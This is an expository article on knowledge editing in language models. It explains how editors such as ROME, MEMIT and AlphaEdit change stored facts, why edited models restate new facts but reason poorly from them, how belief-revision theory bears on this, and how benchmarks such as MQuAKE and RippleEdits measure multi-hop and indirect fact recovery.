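# Indirect fact recovery and reasoning from edited facts in language models

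## Restating an edited fact and reasoning from it

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's answer to a factual question without retraining the model from scratch. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong or go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one of them is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore built editors that change one fact at a time or a batch of them. Edited models can usually restate the new fact well, even in different words. They do much worse when a question requires reasoning from it, and their other answers often still reflect the old fact.

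Take Lena Hart, an invented person whom a model describes as a citizen of Italy. An editor changes the model so that it describes her as a citizen of Japan. Three questions then test the change:

1. Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of?
2. Of which country does Lena Hart hold citizenship?
3. Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?

A typical edited model answers "Japan" to the first two. The right answer to the third is now the Emperor of Japan, but the model often names the president of Italy, or just answers "Japan" again. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on questions of this sort. After training on the new facts, the models recalled them 97–100% of the time, and they already knew 86–91% of the further facts that the harder questions require, such as who heads which state. Yet they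 answered only about 30% of the harder questions correctly. Editing doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the same models combined two facts they had known before editing only about half the time when they had to answer without written steps. That rate is the fair baseline for the edited facts, and 30% is still well below it.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this as (s, r, o → o\*) in *MQuAKE*. For Lena Hart, the edit is (Lena Hart, country of citizenship, Italy → Japan). The original fact is what the model answered before the edit, and the new fact is what the edit makes it answer. In many test edits, the new fact is deliberately false, because a false fact is unlikely to have been in the training text already.

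Efficacy is how often the edited model gives, or at least prefers, the new answer to the question that the edit targeted. One common version, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), counts a success whenever the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the original one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. This test is fairly easy to pass. GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, passed it in 22% of the paper's test cases before any editing. A stricter version requires the new object to be the model's top prediction. Paraphrase success applies the same test to rewordings of the question, like question 2 above.

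Question 3 is a two-hop question, which requires two facts in sequence. The object of the first fact is the subject of the second and is called the bridge entity (Japan, in the example). How much reasoning the question requires depends on which fact was edited. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which country the world's tallest building is in. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the right answer becomes France, a word that doesn't appear in the edit. If the edit instead moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the right answer is "Spain", the word the edit made the model produce, so the model can answer with little or no reasoning. Fine-tuned models in Shi's tests were right 81–89% of the time when the answer was the word written by the edit. The informative test is therefore the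 bridge question, a two-hop question in which the edited object is the bridge entity and never the answer.

All of this concerns latent reasoning, in which the model combines facts internally and answers immediately. The gap narrows with visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps first. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that edited chat models often answer multi-hop questions correctly when allowed to reply as they normally would.

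### How the editors work

Most editors act on particular places inside the network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-7B, one of Shi's models, has 28). At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The layer updates this state using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the token's own state. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token. Activation patching tests what a single hidden state contributes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the hidden states. The experimenter then runs "The Colosseum is in", which normally yields "Rome", but overwrites the state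 at one layer and one token with the stored state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that one state was enough to carry the difference. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing as another name for the technique.

A locate-then-edit method identifies specific weights and changes them to alter one association. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which became the template for such methods. To find where to edit, they ran factual sentences through GPT-2 XL three times: once normally, once with random noise on the subject's name, and once with the noise but with a single hidden state restored to its clean value. Over 1,000 sentences, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring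 one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points, and most of that effect came through the feed-forward networks. They hypothesized that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers work like a lookup table, with the subject as the key and what the model has stored about the subject as the value.

The edit then takes three steps. ROME computes a key *k* for "Lena Hart" by averaging the feed-forward network's inner activations at the end of her name over a few dozen short texts. Next it searches for an output *v* that makes the model predict "Japan" when the prompt asks for her citizenship, with a penalty if the model's continuation of "Lena Hart is a" drifts from what it was. Finally it changes the weight matrix *W* so that *k* now produces *v*. In simplified form the change is

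Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying Δ by *k* gives exactly the missing difference, v − Wk. Multiplying it by a key at right angles to *k* gives zero, so the edit doesn't affect subjects whose keys are very different from Lena Hart's, but it does affect those with similar keys. (ROME's full formula also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text, to disturb those as little as possible.) The edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

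ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands at once and spreads the change over a range of layers, the third to the eighth in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact it works out which hidden state at the last of these layers would make the model give the new answer, and then has every layer supply a roughly equal part of the difference. Within a layer it solves a least-squares problem:

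Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R is the gap between the outputs those keys should produce and the outputs they produce now. C₀, estimated from a sample of text, represents everything the layer already stores. Increasing C₀ makes MEMIT preserve old facts better but fit new ones less well.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the trade-off between making an edit and preserving other facts. The method collects keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, computes a projection P onto the directions that those keys leave (almost) unused, and applies ΔP in place of Δ. Since PK₀ = 0, (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for all the sampled keys stay the same. The proof is sound but covers only those keys, and a question about a neighboring subject can produce a key outside the sample. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*,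 made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B and confirmed the main results, with 99% efficacy and 93% paraphrase success. In the same run, however, the score on neighboring facts that should not have changed fell from 89% to 69%, and performance declined further after about 5,000 edits.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all look for weights that make the model produce "Japan" after a sentence about Lena Hart's citizenship, and nothing in the calculation involves heads of state. This target also doesn't fully determine the rule that the model ends up with. Ye and colleagues observe that "Lena Hart's citizenship is Japan" and "whenever Lena Hart comes up, answer Japan" fit the edit equally well. Under the second rule, the model would answer "Japan" even when asked for her profession. When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about another property of the edited subject, the models rated the new object above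 the correct answer in 70–75% of cases.

Fine-tuning trains the model further without first searching for a location to edit. In Shi's version, the model trains on the edit sentence and six rewordings of it, going through them 40 times and adjusting small matrices added to every layer. This raises the probability of "Japan" in each of the seven sentences, none of which mentions the Emperor. Good paraphrase success is hardly surprising, since the training text includes rewordings.

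The remaining approach puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, place a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question. On their tests of an edit's consequences, this did better on average than the editing methods that change weights. However, the edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt, and the original fact remains in the weights.

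### Two directions of testing

Two kinds of test of an edit are called "indirect", and they are easy to confuse. The first kind, which includes the head-of-state question, checks whether the model can combine the new fact with other facts to reach a conclusion the edit never stated. The second kind checks whether the original fact still follows from everything the edit left in place. Suppose an edit changes Lena Hart's citizenship, but the edited model still answers that she plays football for the Azzurre and that the Azzurre represent Italy. Since players on a national team must be citizens, her original Italian citizenship can be inferred from these answers without asking about citizenship.

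*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests for this possibility. In its main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. When asked directly, the model answers Ilvermorny, but its other answers still place Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. The paper uses "indirect fact recovery" (IFR) to mean both the degree to which the original fact can still be deduced in this way and the score that measures it.

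Whether a model can reason from the new fact does not show whether the original fact can still be recovered, or vice versa. An edited model might correctly name the Emperor of Japan as Lena Hart's head of state but also answer that she plays for the Azzurre, and a second question about that team would recover Italy. A cruder edit might garble much of what the model had stored about her. The model would then no longer give her team, which closes that route to Italy, but it would also just repeat "Japan" when asked for her head of state. The original fact would be gone, and the new one would be useless for reasoning. Both failures can also appear in a single answer. If a model wrongly names the president of Italy, it has failed to use the new fact and has revealed the original one.

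The cruder edit also does badly on preservation, which is how far facts that should not change stay as they were. Papers measure preservation in several ways. Cohen and colleagues check only that adding a new object keeps the existing ones, so that someone given a new sibling still has their other siblings. Baser and colleagues take facts about other subjects in the surrounding network, such as Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts, and average the probability of the right answer after the edit relative to before. Under their definition, preservation conflicts with removing the original fact, because the facts worth preserving are often the ones from which it can be recovered. To score well on both, an editor would have to change some linked facts and keep others, and none of the formulas above includes a way to determine which.

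The purpose of an edit determines how much it matters that the model reasons from the new fact and that no one can recover the old one. For a correction, reasoning from the new fact matters more. A medical assistant that recites the new guideline but still recommends treatment according to the old one has not really been corrected, though it may be harmless if someone can work out the old guideline. For private data, preventing recovery matters more. If an edit replaces someone's home address with a placeholder, nobody needs the model to draw conclusions from the placeholder, but the edit fails if any chain of questions leads back to the real address. Safety researchers sometimes implant a false fact to see how a model behaves when it takes that fact to be true. One method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that presuppose the fact. Both requirements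 apply here, since the model has to act on the implanted fact in situations the documents never described, and the experiment fails if the model can reason its way back to the truth.

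## What should follow from an edit, in logic and in learning theory

### What makes a stored fact a premise

Someone who learns that Lena Hart is a Japanese citizen can conclude that an emperor is her head of state, that she needs no visa for Tokyo, and that a prize open only to Europeans is probably closed to her. Each conclusion combines the new fact with something the person already believes. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He treats this as one of two marks of a belief.

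Stich contrasts beliefs with what he calls subdoxastic states, which carry information and help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs. Fluent speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, and Stich supposes for the sake of argument that they do it with stored rules of grammar. A speaker might come to believe that if one such rule, *r*, is a rule of her language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes *r*, perhaps because she is a linguist, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If her language-processing machinery merely stores *r*, she won't draw that conclusion, even though she relies on *r* whenever she listens to someone talk. The stored rule can lead to beliefs about what people said and whether it was grammatical, but to hardly any others.

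The Chomsky example can be turned into a test for a language model with little change. After the edit, the tester supplies a conditional that the model can't have seen before, such as "If Lena Hart is a Japanese citizen, her parcel goes to the Osaka office", and asks where the parcel goes. The tester then repeats this with conditionals about other topics, such as tax, sport and inheritance. The test needs varied topics because even a subdoxastic state has a few inferential links, so one success proves little. The head-of-state question works the same way, except that the second premise has to come from the model's memory, and the tester must first check that it is there. Stich doesn't require believers to draw every valid inference, since people don't, so the model's reasoning from unedited facts remains the right baseline. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, apply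 much the same criterion to practical tasks. A model that accepts the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F should use that temperature when it writes oven software and account for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.

Stich's other mark of a belief is access, meaning that people can normally report what they believe. In his main examples, a state has both marks or neither. Speakers, for instance, can neither state their stored grammar rules nor reason from them. Stich suspected this was no accident but had no explanation for it. A model can reliably report edited facts but often can't reason from them, so the two marks don't always occur together. Efficacy and paraphrase success measure something close to access, so a model can score perfectly on both with almost no integration.

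### Which beliefs give way

What a model ought to conclude from an edit is often unclear even to a perfect reasoner. Suppose that after the Harry Potter edit, which changes his school to Ilvermorny, the model keeps the following beliefs:

1. Harry is in Gryffindor.
2. Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts.
3. A pupil in a house attends the school that the house belongs to.
4. Nobody attends two schools.

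Beliefs 1 to 3 imply that Harry attends Hogwarts, and together with belief 4 they contradict the edit. Discussions of the example usually mention only beliefs 1 and 2, but the contradiction also requires 3 and 4. Giving up any one of the four removes the contradiction. Without belief 1, Harry is in some other house, presumably one of Ilvermorny's. Without belief 2, Gryffindor may have moved, along with Ron and Hermione. Without belief 3, Harry could be an honorary Gryffindor who studies elsewhere. Without belief 4, he could have attended both schools, which is consistent but keeps the original fact, and the edit was meant to replace Hogwarts. Logic gives no reason to give up one of the other three beliefs rather than another.

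Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, gives an example with the same structure. A database has four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so the database's owner must remove one of the entries. If the owner removes the first, they still have to decide what to put in its place. "All European swans except this one are white" and "All European swans except some Swedish ones are white" both followed from the old entry and are consistent with the black bird.

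The usual answer is to change as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the dominant theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. If K is everything an agent believes and p is the new information, then

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up enough of K that it no longer implies that p is false (÷), then adds p along with its consequences (+). To keep the loss small, the theory uses the "remainders" of K, which are the parts of K that don't imply the unwanted conclusion but would if any one of the discarded beliefs were restored. If the unwanted conclusion is "Harry attends Hogwarts", the list above has three remainders: {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. Each discards exactly one belief, so counting losses doesn't decide between them. AGM proper works with everything that follows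 from the list, which takes more bookkeeping but doesn't settle the choice either. Keeping only what all three remainders share would be far too cautious, since only belief 4 would remain.

Choosing which belief to give up requires a ranking. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how entrenched they are, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. We should normally give up a single observation before a law of nature. Belief 3 is a general rule, belief 2 matters for every pupil in Gryffindor, and belief 1 matters mostly for Harry, so by this standard belief 1 should go. I think most readers would agree, but the ranking depends on a judgment about what is useful, and someone writing a story in which Gryffindor moves to America would rank the beliefs differently.

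Philosophers also dispute the rules of minimal change. Under AGM's Recovery postulate, an agent who gives up a belief and later takes it back should regain all the beliefs lost with it. The encyclopedia describes someone who believes that George is a mass murderer, then stops believing that he is a criminal, and then learns that he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, Recovery would restore the belief that George is a mass murderer. Another disputed postulate, Success, requires the agent to accept all new information. Critics reply that a reasonable agent may refuse to believe some of it. The counterpart of Success in model editing is efficacy.

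A benchmark has to mark answers right or wrong, so its builders must choose which consequences of an edit count. Baser and colleagues' scoring requires Gryffindor to stay at Hogwarts and, in practice, Harry to leave Gryffindor. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effects of an edit as all the facts a model must add, change or delete to reflect the world after it. That set can be enormous, so they test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object, using hand-written rules for each relation. One of their tests checks that facts about the subject stay the same when the edit has no bearing on them. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling shouldn't change his mother. Under such a test, "Harry is in Gryffindor" counts as an error if the person writing the rules thought of a pupil's house as depending on the school, and as a success if they didn't.

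Slocum and colleagues deal with the problem by writing a longer edit, several paragraphs about a world in which the implanted fact is true, with background and implications. If a one-sentence edit says that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, it leaves open whether the Earth's year has a different length or something keeps it the same. The longer description can specify which.

This underdetermination affects some tests much more than others. If Lena Hart becomes Japanese, working out her new head of state doesn't require choosing a ranking, because no belief about Japan conflicts with the edit. A model that gets this kind of bridge question wrong has made a mistake on any reasonable view. But whether she should still play for the Azzurre depends on the ranking chosen, and tests for indirect fact recovery depend heavily on such choices.

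### An edited model beside an ideal reasoner

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies the philosophical difficulties to language models and lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what an edit means. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can list the consequences, which might include the Apollo crews having brought back cheese and reported it as rock. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or conversational context, which people use to decide what a claim means and how far to trust it. The right conclusions also depend on the reasoner's other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked the model's other beliefs.

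Edits are also hard to score. Experts could reasonably give different probabilities that a newly discovered animal is venomous, given that it is a vertebrate, and no agreed method exists for combining their estimates into one correct answer. It is also unclear whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. Its training text has many authors who disagree, so the model may be closer to a simulator of different people, and then it isn't clear whose belief the edit changes. This makes it hard to diagnose why an edited model contradicts itself. The editing method may be at fault, the model may never have been able to keep its answers consistent, or it may just be imitating its training text.

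Hase and colleagues then built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took entities such as people and places from the Wikidata database and added five dependencies between properties. For example, where someone studied makes certain occupations more likely, and where they were born makes certain citizenships more likely. From this they generated a 204-million-token corpus containing 100,000 true facts and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on it from scratch. The model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

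The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that counts sentences in the same corpus. It starts with one imaginary observation for every possible school and adds one for each sentence that places the person there. For occupation it calculates

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all schools. An edit enters as one very heavy observation, worth 1,000 sentences in one version. To take invented numbers, suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences place a woman at the first and none at the second. The second school then has a probability of 1/10. If 5% of the first school's graduates are politicians and 70% of the second's, the probability that she is a politician is 0.115. After an edit that moves her to the second school, that school's probability is 1001/1010, and the probability that she is a politician rises to about 0.69.

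The language model rarely changed its answers to linked questions as the ideal reasoner did. Hase and colleagues edited the model by fine-tuning a small correction to its feed-forward weights, and tested it on 5,000 cases. When an edit changed the ideal reasoner's answer to the linked question, the model gave the new answer to the edited question 100% of the time, but its agreement with the reasoner on the linked question fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. Answers about other people hardly changed. One edit moved Grace Stone Coates to a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. It also didn't come to accept the edited sentence with the words "is true" added at the end.

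A score of 1% is about as bad as possible, but this is an early result from a small model and one kind of edit. As Hase and colleagues acknowledge, the model hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edit. The comparison also favors the reasoner, which knew the five dependencies in advance and, as the formula shows, works out occupation through schooling. The language model learned from sentences, many of which state people's occupations outright, so it could do well in training by memorizing them and may never have needed to derive anyone's occupation from their school. A human reader who had seen Coates described as a producer many times might not change their mind on learning where she studied, either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an edit doesn't spread to a related fact the model has learned separately, but weaker evidence about bridge questions,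 where the model may have no separately learned answer and has to combine two facts to get one.

### Why fitting the edit leaves other answers open

One of the twelve problems leads from philosophy to learning theory. Hase and colleagues ask why a few training steps on one sentence should amount to a rational change of belief, when ordinary training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise anything. Ye and colleagues give a more precise reason for doubt, which rests on identifiability, the question of whether the data are enough to single out one model. An edit sets a target distribution p, which puts all its weight on text such as "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan". The usual measure of how far the edited model's distribution P is from that target is

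KL(p ‖ P) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / P(x)]

where the sum runs over texts x. A text that begins with the head-of-state question isn't part of the edit, so p(x) = 0 and its term disappears. One model could continue the question with "the Emperor", a second with "the president of Italy" and a third with "Japan", and all three could fit the edit perfectly. Nothing in the target distinguishes them.

The argument is sound, but it proves only that fitting the edit doesn't guarantee the right answer elsewhere, not that the right answer is unlikely. Every learner that goes beyond its examples lacks that guarantee. For example, ten points on a straight line don't logically determine the eleventh, but people usually predict it correctly.

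The argument also cannot explain on its own why edited models are better at restating a new fact than at reasoning from it, because it applies equally to both. If the edit contains only "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", then "Of which country does Lena Hart hold citizenship?" also has probability zero under p, and the model could answer it in any way. Yet in the tests by Ye and colleagues, MEMIT-edited models preferred the new answer on reworded questions in 96–99% of cases, compared with 8–16% before editing. Something other than the target must favor the right answer on rewordings but not on bridge questions. Learning theorists call such a tendency an inductive bias. Some of it comes from the unedited model, and the rest from the editor.

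Comparing several editors that make the same edits to the same model shows how much the results depend on the editor. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B gave the new object a higher probability than the original one (for rewordings) or than the correct answer (for the other questions). MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into more targeted ones.

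| Editor | Same question, reworded | Another question about the same subject | Same question about another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 88 | 92 |
| MEND | 78 | 26 | 60 |
| ROME | 99 | 57 | 16 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 73 | 18 |

All four editors scored above 99% on the edited question, but the edited models behaved very differently on other questions. After fine-tuning, the model favored the new answer almost everywhere. In Lena Hart's case, it would tend to favor "Japan" when asked about her profession or about someone else's citizenship. After MEMIT, the model usually didn't favor the new answer for other people, but it often did for other questions about the subject. The pattern also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Before editing, the three models made this error in only 2–6% of cases.

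MEMIT's design accounts for much of this. Like ROME, it takes its key from the end of the subject's name, where attention can bring in only earlier tokens. The state at "Hart" is therefore identical in "Lena Hart is a citizen of" and "Lena Hart's profession is", since the words that distinguish the two questions come later. The edited layers add the same push toward "Japan" in both cases, and whether it affects the answer depends on the rest of the network. This helps to explain the success on rewordings, which contain the same name and have the same answer. It also helps to explain some of the reasoning failures on bridge questions, which contain the name but for which "Japan" is the wrong answer. MEMIT-edited models preferred the new object to the correct one on 29–45% of multi-hop questions, up from 5–14% before editing.

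A setting that most researchers had treated as a technical detail also changed how the model answered questions outside the edit's target, even though the target stayed the same. When MEMIT searches for the internal state that will produce the new answer, it takes large steps (a learning rate of 0.5) and shrinks the result if it grows too big. Many later editors, including AlphaEdit, copied this setting. Ye and colleagues found that it produces states whose size is well outside the model's normal range. They brought the states back into that range by reducing the learning rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a variant that adds three special constraints to stop the new answer from spreading to the wrong questions.

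One remedy is to add the edit's consequences to the training text, so that the target includes the head-of-state question. This takes more data and computation for every edit, and someone must first decide what the consequences are. Ye and colleagues prefer to rely on the model's own ability to combine facts when it answers at length.

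## Test questions whose answer depends on the new fact

Since 2023, researchers have mostly used two benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, to measure how much an edit affects a model's answers beyond the edited sentence itself. Both consist of questions built from chains of Wikidata facts. Their overall scores are easy to misread because they average questions that require reasoning from the new fact with questions that a model can answer by repeating it.

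### MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues chose 37 relations, such as employer and country of citizenship, and kept the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia. They then sampled chains of two to four linked facts and discarded every chain with a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall on its own. ChatGPT wrote three questions for each chain, all with the same meaning and naming only the first entity. Finally, Zhong and colleagues replaced the objects of one or more facts in the chain with false ones, and kept the case only if this changed the final answer.

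One chain leads from WALL-E to the city where its creator's employer has its headquarters. Before the edits, the creator is Andrew Stanton, whose employer is Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits change WALL-E's creator to James Watt and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, so the answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

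The full set has 9,218 such cases, and the published scores come from a subset of 3,000. A second part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister.

Zhong and colleagues report three scores. The first is the share of edited facts that the model recalls. The second is the share of cases in which it recalls every fact in the chain when asked about each separately. The third, multi-hop accuracy, is the share of cases in which it correctly answers at least one of the three phrasings of the multi-hop question. The table gives the percentages for GPT-J, edited for one case at a time.

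| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The fine-tuning row is weak evidence about reasoning because the model learned fewer than half of the facts. This version of fine-tuning changed only one layer and limited how far the weights could move. The gap between recall and reasoning is clearest with MEMIT, where the edited model recalled every fact it needed in 91% of cases but answered only 7% of the multi-hop questions. Vicuna-7B recalled 99.7% of the facts that ROME wrote but answered only 6.9% of the multi-hop questions. On MQuAKE-T, GPT-J recalled all the facts that ROME or MEMIT wrote but answered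 only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions.

These results made the problem widely known, but they are dated, since GPT-J is from 2021. The averages also hide large differences between short and long chains. When GPT-J edited by ROME wrote out its reasoning steps, it answered 37% of the two-hop questions, close to the 40% before editing, but only 10% of the three-hop and 8% of the four-hop questions. Longer chains usually contained more edits too, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from length alone.

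Scores fell further when Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for many cases at once. With written steps, MEMIT's accuracy dropped from 11.8% for single cases to 5.4% for all 3,000 together. Editing in batches also exposed a fault in the benchmark. Suppose one case makes Lena Hart Japanese while another depends on her being Italian. Each case is fine alone, but no model can answer both correctly after receiving all the edits. Batch results on the original subset may therefore penalize an editor for making the changes it was given. Zhong and colleagues removed such conflicts from the subset in September 2024, and they credit Henry Zhong of Rice University with pointing out the evaluation problem. In *MQuAKE-Remastered* (2025), he, Lu and colleagues argue that multi-hop editing can advance only with reliable evaluations. Conflicts between cases don't affect the table above, because each case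 there was edited and tested separately.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues wanted to cover more kinds of consequence. They collected 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular entities. They used the recent facts directly as edits. For the others, they replaced the true object with a false one of the same type, for example Paris with London as the capital of France. They used hand-written rules and templates to produce about 19 to 27 questions per edit, in six categories. The paper's running example adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

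| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
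| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Subject aliasing is close to rewording, since the question is the same one the edit targeted, but with a longer form of the subject's name. Logical generalization requires a rule, here that siblinghood is symmetric. Both compositionality tests require a second fact. In the first, the edit supplies the bridge entity, Carminowe, and the answer is something the model had already learned about him, so this is a bridge question. In the second, the bridge entity is Prince, whom the question doesn't name, and the answer is the new object from the edit.

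Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues removed all failed edits and all questions that relied on facts the model hadn't known. For GPT-2, this left only 29% of the questions about recent facts. The model then answered each remaining question in up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right entity.

Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 87% for every combination of model and editor. The other tests were much harder. Across the three groups of facts, GPT-2 edited by ROME averaged 27% on logical generalization and 38% on each of the compositionality tests. MEND did better on logical generalization (39%) but worse on the compositionality tests (17% and 14%), so neither editor was better on all of these. Logical generalization was harder for facts about popular entities. GPT-J edited by ROME scored 5.5% on these, compared with 54% on random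 facts. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular entity affects more facts.

Stating the new fact in the prompt gave an average score more than 10 points higher than ROME's for GPT-NeoX, a model of 20 billion parameters, and 29 points higher for LLaMA. For recent facts, GPT-3 answered all the Compositionality I questions and 91% of the Compositionality II questions correctly, but only 33% of those on logical generalization. In a hand check of 100 logical questions, GPT-3 gave non-answers such as "unknown" to 49, which may explain the low score.

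The advantage depends on the prompt and the questions. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested IKE, another method that puts the new fact in the prompt, on 120 RippleEdits edits to popular facts. With IKE, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer to 93% of the questions that asked directly about the edited fact, but it was right on only 6% of the Compositionality I questions, none of the Compositionality II questions and 5% of the aliasing questions.

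### Consequences from mined rules

Writing rules by hand limits a benchmark to the relations its builders thought of. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to automate the rule writing. They took entities from the questions in MQuAKE-T and a second benchmark, MLaKE, and looked up facts about them in the database DBpedia. They then used a program called AMIE3 to find rules in those facts, and a language model to write questions from the rules. In their main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. Because one rule is that spouses tend to share a citizenship, the edited model is then tested on her husband's nationality.

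The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. For example, "University of Padua" gets two thirds of full credit when the right answer is "University of Paris". On the MLaKE questions, GPT-2 Medium edited by ROME scored 16.4 out of 100 on the edited facts and 8.7 on the correlated ones. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large produced the widest gap, with 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the correlated ones. The pattern reversed with a third editor, Knowledge Neurons, which changes the individual neurons that appear to represent a fact. GPT-2 XL edited this way scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the correlated ones.

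Many of the correlated questions probably don't depend on the edit. For example, an unedited model could correctly answer "author" to the published sample question about Carl Sagan's occupation. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that Knowledge Neurons generalizes well, but this is doubtful because a model that doesn't output the new fact can hardly be reasoning from it. The results don't include scores for the unedited models, which would show how many of the questions can be answered without the edit.

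The low direct scores also weaken the comparison for ROME, since models edited with it matched the new answer exactly in fewer than 8% of cases. The rules also describe only tendencies. If Valerie Hobson became Australian, her husband wouldn't necessarily become Australian, so a model that left his nationality unchanged would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Automatic rule mining makes a benchmark easier to extend, but someone still has to check that each answer follows from the edit.

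### When the answer is the word the edit wrote

One of the WALL-E question's two edits supplies its answer, "Beijing", and most of MQuAKE's two-hop questions also have an answer supplied by an edit. Among two-hop cases with one edit, He and colleagues found 240 in which the first fact was edited and 359 in which the second was. Only the 240 are bridge questions. These add up to 599, the number of such cases in the 3,000-case subset. That subset has another 536 two-hop cases in which both facts are edited, so an edit supplies the answer in those too. On this count, 79% of the two-hop cases don't test whether the model can go on from the new fact to a further one.

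Shi found almost the same proportion in the set used to test Qwen2.5-7B, where 241 of 300 two-hop cases ended in the written object. Fine-tuned models do far better on such questions than on bridge questions, so the overall score depends largely on how many of each the test contains. A model that got 81% of the 241 and 30% of the other 59 would score 71% overall, the same as fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and would seem to reason fairly well if only the overall score were reported.

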